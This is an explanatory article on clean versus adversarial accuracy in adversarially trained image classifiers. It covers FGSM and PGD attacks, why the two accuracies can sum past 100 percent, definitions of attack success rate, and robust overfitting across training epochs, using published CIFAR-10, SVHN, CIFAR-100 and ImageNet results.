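# Clean Accuracy and Adversarial Accuracy During Adversarial Training

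## What do clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy measure?

Adversarial training is a way of making image classifiers harder to fool. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks that give an image one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions fit a set of labelled images. Adversarial training does the same, but an algorithm first alters the images, by amounts a person would hardly notice, to push the network towards a wrong answer. Researchers then evaluate the trained network on a test set, which is a separate set of labelled images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the network classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has altered them.

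Both accuracies are measured at a single point in training. Training runs in epochs, each a full pass through the training images, and the weights change throughout. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point, so each checkpoint has its own pair of accuracies. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and many schedules cut it sharply at a few fixed points, called learning-rate drops. For example, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

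### The budget and the two standard attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example: an altered image $x'$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural image $x$ and that the network misclassifies. The number $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The most common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image.

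Most of the results on this subject use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255, which means that an attack may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by at most 8 levels, about 3 percent of the scale, and may change all of them at once. (Some papers write the same budget as 8.) *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set this budget for its public leaderboard of robust CIFAR-10 models, and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the default. The budget has to be small because predictions are scored against the original label. If an attack could turn a cat into a dog, a model that answered "dog" would be right but still be marked wrong.

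To find a damaging change within the budget, attacks use the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the output of a network with weights $\theta$ moves away from the correct label $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. An attack raises it by changing $x$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one move:

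$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each value in the image increases. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the best use of the budget would be to push every value the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient, which is what the formula does. Linearity also explains why such faint changes do so much harm. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6 percent on clean images to 99 percent after FGSM with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range.

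Deep networks are only roughly linear, and a gradient taken at $x$ can be a poor guide a few levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back into the allowed region after each step. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\Pi$ clips every value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point inside the budget and, on CIFAR-10, took seven steps of 2 levels each under a budget of 8. Those steps can move a value by up to 14 levels, so clipping is needed to keep it within the budget. The number in names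 such as PGD-7 and PGD-20 is the step count.

### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and training as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution $D$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training uses PGD to approximate it. One training step then goes as follows:

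1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on the images, against the weights as they stand at that moment.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, with the original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new perturbed images. With PGD-7, each update takes seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

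Step 3 might not make progress on the min-max problem, because it improves the weights against one set of perturbed images, and the worst perturbations for the new weights may be different. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction of descent for the whole problem. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Their support for the method is empirical, since the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily throughout their runs.

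They trained on perturbed images only. Other recipes mix in clean images, but in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss on both the clean and perturbed versions of each image and weighted the two equally; *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses the same equal weighting with PGD-20. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used the much larger ImageNet dataset and instead replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions. They gave each perturbed image 0.3 of the weight of a clean one, so the perturbed half of the batch carried less than a quarter of the total weight.

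The choice shows up in both accuracies. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the recipes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 92.20% | 0.00% |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 84.72% | 37.56% |
| Perturbed only | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Training on batches of half clean and half perturbed examples gave about five points more clean accuracy than training on perturbed examples alone, but a little over four points less adversarial accuracy. Competing methods often differ by that much, so a comparison of two papers should start with what their training batches contained.

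### Three accuracies

Write $f(x)$ for the class the network predicts, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ labelled test images, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$\text{adversarial accuracy under attack } A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\big]$$

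$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

The first two formulas use the same $n$ images, one in their original form and the other with adversarial perturbations, so the two accuracies can add up to more than 100 percent.

Adversarial accuracy is defined for a particular attack $A$ run against a particular network. In the evaluations we consider, the attack has full access to the weights of the network being tested. Mądry and colleagues show that the choice of target network matters a lot. Their adversarially trained network classified 50.0 percent of images correctly when PGD-7 ran against that network itself, but 86.0 percent when PGD-7 ran against an ordinarily trained copy. Its clean accuracy was 87.3 percent.

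Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change, so it doesn't depend on a particular attack. Leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It is the ideal figure to have, but computing it by brute force is infeasible. Each colour value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the budget, so one CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ variants. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that methods which prove a lower bound often give one far below the true value.

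### Why a weak attack flatters the network

Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the attack stays within the budget. Suppose the attack produces one altered version of an image. If the network misclassifies that version, the image is not robust. If the network classifies it correctly, adversarial accuracy counts the image as correct, even though the attack may have missed a harmful change within the budget. Every error missed this way raises adversarial accuracy above robust accuracy.

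The results of Mądry and colleagues for a single CIFAR-10 network, with the same weights in every row, make the effect visible:

| Test images | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

The second and last rows test the same network, but the last uses a better search. PGD-20 found errors within the budget for at least 10.3 percent of the test images that the network had classified correctly under FGSM. Later networks do much better than this one, but their accuracies follow the same order. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), one network trained on single-step attacks has a clean accuracy of 43.52 percent, which falls to 23.93 percent under FGSM, 16.64 percent under PGD-50 and 13.09 percent under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks.

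A weak attack introduces a different kind of error from the sampling error in a test score. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Using more images would shrink it, but would not correct for an attack that searches badly. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) shows formally that average loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the true average, whereas loss under one particular attack is biased in the network's favour. The bias can be large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75 percent accuracy under its original evaluation but less than 10 percent under the paper's stronger attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues held up far better, at 47 percent in the same comparison, though the stronger attack could establish only that its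 true accuracy was "<47%".

Simple reasoning can sometimes show that a reported accuracy is misleading. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70 percent accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7 of the pixel range. Any budget above half the range lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A network gives that grey image only one label, so it can be right for at most one class. With several classes of similar size, robust accuracy could not have been anywhere near 70 percent.

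Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many call adversarial accuracy "robust accuracy", and Rice and colleagues call the error rate under PGD "robust error". Their final robust error of 51.4 percent against a 10-step attack is an adversarial accuracy of 48.6 percent under PGD-10, so the robust accuracy in the strict sense is at most 48.6 percent.

### Candidates and successful attacks

The phrase "accuracy on adversarial examples" can be misleading. Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image that the network gets wrong, so every network's accuracy on its own adversarial examples is zero and gives no information about the network.

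Kurakin and colleagues distinguish candidate adversarial images from misclassified ones. A candidate is the output of a procedure meant to approximate the worst allowed change, whether or not it fools the network. A misclassified adversarial image is a candidate that does fool it. With a weak attack, many candidates fail. On ImageNet, FGSM candidates had an error rate of about 63 to 69 percent across budgets from 2 to 32 levels, so the network classified roughly a third of them correctly. Adversarial accuracy is measured on candidates, one for each test image. The perturbed images in a training batch are also candidates, and the network may already classify many of them correctly.

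Attack success rates also need care, because papers differ on whether to count images that the network gets wrong without any attack. On a test set of 10,000 images, the CIFAR-10 network above classifies 8,730 correctly when clean and 4,580 correctly after PGD-20, so its adversarial accuracy is 45.8 percent whichever way successes are counted. Counting every image misclassified after the attack gives 5,420 successes out of 10,000, or 54.2 percent. Counting only images that were classified correctly when clean, and assuming the attack never corrected a wrong answer, gives 4,150 out of 8,730, or 47.5 percent.

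## Why can the two accuracies add up to more than 100 percent?

Clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy are each a percentage of the full test set, so an image that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack counts towards both. In the same way, 85 percent of a school class can pass mathematics while 55 percent pass French. Each accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so their sum can be anywhere from 0 to 200 percent.

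Published sums are often well above 100. An adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues had 77.6 percent clean accuracy and 73.5 percent against a single-step attack with a budget of 2 levels, which makes 151.1. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, includes a CIFAR-10 model with 95.51 percent clean accuracy and 87.28 percent under AutoAttack, or 182.8 in total. (Its budget limits the straight-line distance between the two images, the $\ell_2$ norm, and not the change to each value.)

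The sum also depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a set of ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. One network has a clean accuracy of 69.6 percent, and its accuracy is 48.4 percent under PGD-100 and 42.4 percent under AutoAttack. Its sum is therefore 118.0 percent with PGD-100 and 112.0 percent with AutoAttack.

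The two accuracies can be measured on different sets of images. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers sometimes run them on only part of the test set. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, notes that some of the published accuracies it rechecked were measured on a subset. If clean accuracy is measured on 10,000 images and adversarial accuracy on 1,000 of them, the sum can still exceed 100 percent because each accuracy is a percentage of its own set. Counting the images classified correctly both with and without the attack requires using the same images for both measurements, which the rest of this section assumes.

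### The joint table

Take an invented test set of 10,000 images. A network classifies 8,500 of them correctly when they are clean and 5,500 correctly after an attack, so its accuracies are 85 and 55 percent and their sum is 140. Sorting the images by both results at once gives a joint table with four counts. Here are two networks, P and Q, that both fit the description:

| Number of images | Network P | Network Q |
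|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 5,500 | 5,300 |
| Right only when clean | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Right only when attacked | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong on both versions | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **10,000** |

For both networks, the first two rows add up to 8,500 and the first and third rows add up to 5,500. The difference is that the attack on network Q turned 200 wrong answers into right ones. Because both networks have the same adversarial accuracy, it must also have turned 200 more right answers into wrong ones than the attack on the other network did.

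The accuracies alone can't distinguish P from Q, because the table has four unknown counts and the accuracies and the test set size give only three equations. One more count would be enough to find the rest. For example, if a paper also reported that the model classified 200 images correctly only when they were attacked, readers could find the other three counts by subtraction.

### Where the extra 40 percent comes from

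Write each row of the table as a share of the test set. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \text{right on both} + \text{right only when clean}$$

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{right on both} + \text{right only when attacked}$$

Adding these counts the images that are right on both versions twice, the images that are right on one version once, and the images that are wrong on both not at all. The four shares total 100 percent, so the two middle shares together equal 100 percent minus "right on both" minus "wrong on both". Substituting that gives

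$$\text{clean} + \text{adversarial} = 100\% + \text{right on both} - \text{wrong on both}$$

The sum is 100 + 55 − 15 for network P and 100 + 53 − 13 for network Q, which is 140 in both cases. The sum exceeds 100 exactly when the network classifies more images correctly in both versions than incorrectly in both.

The clean and adversarial accuracies of an undefended network often add up to less than 100 percent. The CIFAR-10 network that Tsipras and colleagues trained on clean images alone had 92.20 percent clean accuracy and 0.00 percent accuracy under PGD. It therefore classified no image correctly in both versions, and it misclassified 7.80 percent of the images in both. The sum equals 100 percent plus the share of images classified correctly in both versions, minus the share misclassified in both, which here is 100 + 0 − 7.80, or 92.20 percent.

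Subtracting the two accuracies gives a second identity:

$$\text{clean} - \text{adversarial} = \text{right only when clean} - \text{right only when attacked}$$

Networks P and Q both have a 30-point gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. The attack made 3,000 of P's correct answers wrong and corrected none, while it made 3,200 of Q's correct answers wrong and corrected 200. Whenever an attack corrects some answers, the gap understates how many it made wrong. If it corrects more than it makes wrong, adversarial accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, as Kurakin and colleagues found with FGSM.

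### How large the overlap can be

The accuracies don't fix the number of images that are right on both versions, but they do limit it. It can't exceed the smaller of the two counts, which is 5,500 here. For the lower limit, start from the 1,500 images that the network gets wrong when clean. Even if all 1,500 were right after the attack, the other 4,000 of the 5,500 would have to come from images that were right when clean. The overlap is therefore between 4,000 and 5,500 images. In general,

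$$\max(0,\ \text{clean} + \text{adversarial} - 100\%) \;\le\; \text{right on both} \;\le\; \min(\text{clean},\ \text{adversarial})$$

When the two accuracies add up to more than 100 percent, the share of images classified correctly in both their clean and adversarial versions must be at least as large as the excess over 100. In the ImageNet example of Kurakin and colleagues, that share was between 51.1 and 73.5 percent.

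At the lower limit, the joint table would read 4,000 / 4,500 / 1,500 / 0, meaning the attack had corrected all of the network's original mistakes. An attack that works at all should give an overlap near the upper limit, where images that were wrong stay wrong. Multiplying the accuracies would also be a mistake. The product of 85 and 55 percent, 46.75 percent, would be the overlap only if images that the network gets wrong when clean were as likely as any others to be right after the attack.

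### Can an attack correct a mistake?

The third row of the table looks odd because an attack is supposed to cause errors. The row may or may not be able to contain images, depending on how the evaluation treats an image that the model misclassified before the attack.

Under the strict definition of robust accuracy, the row is always empty, because an image misclassified when clean already counts as a failure. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, requiring an image to be classified correctly when clean and to keep the same predicted label under every change within the budget.

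An evaluation with real attacks can follow the same rule. The simplest way is to attack only the images that the network gets right and count all the others as wrong, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, do. Another way builds on advice from Carlini and colleagues, who recommend taking the worst result for each image over all attacks, and not the average result of the worst attack. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, this gives

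$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\big]$$

AutoAttack takes the worst result of four attacks, so an image counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. Taking the worst of several attacks doesn't guarantee that the third row is empty, because an image that is misclassified when clean could in principle be classified correctly under all of them. The row is certain to be empty if $\mathcal{A}$ also includes leaving the image unchanged.

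An image that the network originally got wrong can count as correct under attack if the evaluation attacks every image and scores only the final output. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three software libraries (Foolbox, cleverhans and ART) runs all its steps without checking whether the network already misclassifies the image, so the last image might be one that the network classifies correctly. PGD's steps are meant to raise the loss, which should keep a wrong answer wrong, but a step can overshoot.

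This requires correctly classified images close to the misclassified ones. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) raised the possibility of "natural adversarial images", which a network misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), Tao, Feng and colleagues searched for such changes by running PGD in reverse, so that it lowered the loss, with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network had 95.41 percent accuracy on clean images, 0.00 percent after normal PGD and 100.00 percent after reversed PGD, so every image it had misclassified had a version within the budget that it classified correctly.

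The reversed PGD experiment shows only that corrections exist, because reversed PGD looks for them. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that a normal attack can also produce them. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on single-step attacks and sorted the training images at each epoch into the four rows of the joint table, splitting "wrong on both" by whether the attack changed the wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Around epoch 91 the network went through catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of accuracy against multi-step attacks. From then on, the single-step attack corrected most of the images that the network misclassified when clean. This is an extreme case, measured on training images in a failing network. The third row should be small in a sound evaluation, but readers have to assume that it is when a paper gives only the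 two accuracies.

### A split that does total 100 percent

There is a way to divide the test set so that the parts add up to 100. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from errors instead of accuracies:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of images that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed change, including no change. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share it gets wrong when they are clean. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right when they are clean, but that lie close enough to its decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes, for an allowed change to carry them across. Every image counted in the robust error is counted in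 exactly one of the other two, so $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$.

Robust accuracy is whatever remains, which gives the three-part split:

$$\text{robust accuracy} + \text{boundary error} + \text{natural error} = 100\%$$

Clean accuracy is the sum of the first two parts. Adding robust accuracy to it counts the robust images twice, so the total can exceed 100 percent.

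If the attack on network P found every breakable image, P's images would split into 55 percent robust, 30 percent boundary error and 15 percent natural error. Network Q classified 200 images correctly only when they were attacked. Because it got the clean versions wrong, those images count as natural error, so at most 53 percent of Q's images can be robust, even though its adversarial accuracy is 55 percent. The share of images a network classifies correctly both clean and attacked is always at least as tight an upper bound on robust accuracy as adversarial accuracy is, and calculating it requires only the two sets of predictions the evaluation already has.

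Real attacks miss some breakable images, so the measured boundary error is usually too low and the robust share too high. The natural error on the test set doesn't depend on the attack. *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System* (2023) divides a network's results on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images into the same three parts: correct, misclassified and successfully attacked. The misclassified part was 22.54 percent for every attack, while the split of the other 77.46 percent between correct and successfully attacked changed.

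Wang and colleagues use the word "boundary" more narrowly. They call an image a boundary sample if the model classifies it correctly when it is clean but an attack can cause a misclassification with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255 instead of 8/255. Such images make up only part of the boundary error.

### Attack success rate

Papers differ on which images an attack success rate counts, and the joint table separates at least three versions of it:

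| What counts as a success | Divided by | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean, wrong after the attack | All images | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Right when clean, wrong after the attack | Images right when clean | 35.3% | 37.6% |
| Wrong after the attack | All images | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide by the number of images classified correctly before the attack, as does *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image recognition. *SAIPAS* calls the result the fooling rate and mentions "attack success rate" and "error rate" as other names. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) instead counts every misclassified attacked image, which gives 45 percent here.

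*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully perturbed images by the number of all images. For network P, that would be 30 percent if an attack can succeed only on images the network originally classified correctly. But the paper also says its rate carries the same information as robust accuracy, which fits 45 percent better, since 45 is 100 minus the adversarial accuracy of 55. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a wider version of this problem, in which some attack papers report a success rate at a fixed budget and others report the median size of the change needed, so their results can't be compared directly.

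The second definition has a convenient link to the accuracies. If the evaluation counts images that were wrong when clean as wrong after the attack too, then, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note,

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

For network P, 0.85 × (1 − 0.353) gives 0.55, which matches its adversarial accuracy. For network Q, 0.85 × (1 − 0.376) gives 0.53, two points below the adversarial accuracy in the joint table, because the formula leaves out the 200 images that Q classifies correctly only after the attack.

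Clean accuracy and attack success rate can also add up to more than 100 percent, because an image that the network classifies correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack counts towards both. For network P, the two rates are 85 and 35.3 percent, which add up to 120.3. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained on clean images had a clean accuracy of 92.20 percent, and PGD made it misclassify every image it had got right, so the attack success rate was 100 percent and the sum is 192.20. Of the rates in the table, only the one given as 45 percent always adds up to 100 with one of the accuracies, namely adversarial accuracy.

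*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success rate, which counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack, because robust accuracy depends on both the network's clean accuracy and its resistance to the attack. If a network with 70 percent clean accuracy loses 35.3 percent of its correct answers, the same share as network P, its robust accuracy is about 45 percent. That is ten points below P's, though the two networks resist the attack equally well. However, attack success rate can hide a bad classifier. A network that gives every image the same label has an attack success rate of zero because its answer never changes.

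### Does a sum above 100 rule out a trade-off?

In a trade-off, one accuracy falls as the other rises, from one model to another or from one epoch to the next. A single sum can't show whether that happened. Suppose a network ends at 85 percent clean accuracy and 55 percent adversarial accuracy, for a sum of 140. If it started at 80 and 40, it gained on both. If it started at 90 and 50, it gave up five points of clean accuracy for five points of adversarial accuracy.

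Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly is always right on clean inputs, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time on both clean and attacked inputs. Moving from the first classifier to the second lowers clean accuracy by 50 points and raises robust accuracy by 50 points, so the two accuracies add up to exactly 100 percent in both cases.

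In their experiments, the trade-off appears with sums well above 100. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a loss made of two terms, one for errors on clean images and one for changes in the output within the budget, and varied the weight of the second term:

| Weight on the robustness term | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy (PGD-20) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 117.84% |
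| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 131.69% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 133.49% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 132.36% |

Clean accuracy falls and adversarial accuracy rises at every step down the table. Their sum still rises for most of the table because adversarial accuracy initially rises by more than clean accuracy falls. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 18.2. Between weights of 3 and 5, clean accuracy falls by 2.1 points and adversarial accuracy rises by only 1.0, so the sum starts to fall.

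To find out whether a robust model has lost clean accuracy, we have to compare it with a suitable ordinary model. One of the best-known pairs of ImageNet accuracies in *VanillaBench* is 78.80 percent on clean images and 62.12 percent under AutoAttack, which add up to 140.92 percent. Yet the robust ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* could compare directly with an ordinary model of the same architecture had clean accuracies 8.5 to 20 points lower than the ordinary models.

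## How do the two accuracies change over the epochs of adversarial training?

In a typical run, clean and adversarial accuracy on test images rise together for about the first half of training and then diverge. Rice and colleagues published curves showing this pattern and named it robust overfitting. They trained a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD. They cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150.

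Both accuracies climb until epoch 100, quickly at first and then slowly. When the learning rate first drops, both jump within a few epochs, and adversarial accuracy peaks at 56.8 percent. It then falls to 48.6 percent by the end of training, with most of the decline coming soon after that first learning rate drop. Over the same period, clean accuracy rises slightly, from 86.1 to 86.6 percent.

Adversarial accuracy on test images peaks at a fairly regular point in training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs reached its peak at epoch 108.

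The training images show no sign of trouble:

| Stage | Clean, training images | Adversarial, training images | Clean, test images | Adversarial, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 1 to 100 | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Just after the drop at epoch 100 | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps to its peak |
| Remaining epochs | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Holds or creeps up | Falls |

Adversarial accuracy can end up much higher on training images than on test images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks (a common 18-layer design) to match the class probabilities of a "teacher", a network that is already robust. With one of the teachers, the networks' final adversarial accuracy, averaged over five versions of the method, was about 96 percent on training images and 42.5 percent on test images. Clean accuracy on test images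 was 84.3 percent.

In ordinary training, test performance tends to keep improving slowly until the end, so the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any. But in adversarial training, the last checkpoint can be several points worse than one saved 90 epochs earlier, and the training curves don't show the decline.

### From the best checkpoint to the end of training

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, CIFAR-100 has images like those of CIFAR-10 but in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has much larger photographs. On SVHN and CIFAR-100 they used a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. For CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, they used PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. On ImageNet they continued training a robust network that another group had released, using PGD-5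 and a budget of 4/255.

The accuracies below are 100 minus the reported error rates. The "Best" columns show both accuracies at the checkpoint with the highest adversarial accuracy on the test set. The "End" columns show averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Clean, best | Clean, end | Adversarial, best | Adversarial, end | Sum, best | Sum, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.8% | 90.0% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 150.8% | 144.4% |
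| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 142.9% | 135.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 28.1% | 21.4% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 49.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 100.3% | 64.0% |

On the three small-image datasets, adversarial accuracy falls by 6.6 to 8.2 points while clean accuracy rises by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On ImageNet, both fall, by 22.8 and 13.5 points respectively.

The ImageNet row is much less certain than the others. On CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over the last five epochs, so a fall of 8.2 points is far larger than the noise. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for adversarial accuracy and 14.3 for clean accuracy, and the fall in clean accuracy is about as large as the variation between neighbouring epochs. Every row also has some selection bias, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best checkpoint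 from a fluctuating curve. This bias is small unless the curve fluctuates a lot.

They also trained networks against changes with a limited straight-line length (an $\ell_2$ budget), mostly of 128/255. Adversarial accuracy fell there too, from 74.8 to 73.6 percent on SVHN, from 71.6 to 68.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 43.2 to 37.5 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points on SVHN and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 62.5 to 60.1 percent. So the rule that clean accuracy holds has an exception even among small images. (The paper's commentary on CIFAR-100 has both accuracies getting worse, which is true only for the $\ell_2$ budget.)

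On ImageNet, a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 59.9 to 36.8 percent clean accuracy and from 37.0 to 5.2 percent adversarial accuracy. The fall in clean accuracy is more than three times the standard deviation, which makes it firmer evidence than the ImageNet row in the table. The size of the perturbation budget is unclear. The conference version of the paper by Rice and colleagues gives it as 76/255 in a table and 128/255 in the text, while the preprint's appendix gives a radius of 3. The appendix also gives an attack step size of 0.5. A single step of that size would exceed a budget of 76/255, which is about 0.3, so 3 is probably the right value.

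The main text of the conference version repeats the adversarial error rates but has no table of clean ones, so all the clean accuracies above come from the preprint's appendix. One row of that appendix looks wrong, the one for TRADES, the two-term loss of Zhang and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget. Clean accuracy falls from 84.3 to 66.1 percent, whereas it rises in every other CIFAR-10 row, and even the best adversarial accuracy, 46.4 percent, is about 25 points below what plain PGD training reached with the same budget. Rice and colleagues could find no published settings for TRADES with an $\ell_2$ budget and used their own attack parameters, so poorly chosen settings may explain the result, or it could be a misprint. Either way, the row is weak evidence that clean accuracy collapses late in training.

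Adversarial accuracy also falls late in training when single-step attacks replace PGD or when TRADES replaces the plain loss. With single-step attacks and the 8/255 budget, adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46.3 to 40.2 percent while clean accuracy rose from 86.4 to 87.6 percent. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting in these networks by using a smaller attack step. With TRADES and the same budget, adversarial accuracy fell from 55.0 to 49.4 percent while clean accuracy rose from 84.1 to 85.0 percent.

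### What moves in the joint table

If we assume that no image is right only when attacked, the two accuracies are enough to fill in the joint table, with adversarial accuracy as "right on both" and the gap between the two as "right only when clean":

| Dataset | Right on both | Right only when clean | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% → 54.4% | 28.8% → 35.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% → 48.6% | 29.3% → 38.0% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
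| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% → 21.4% | 24.6% → 32.7% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
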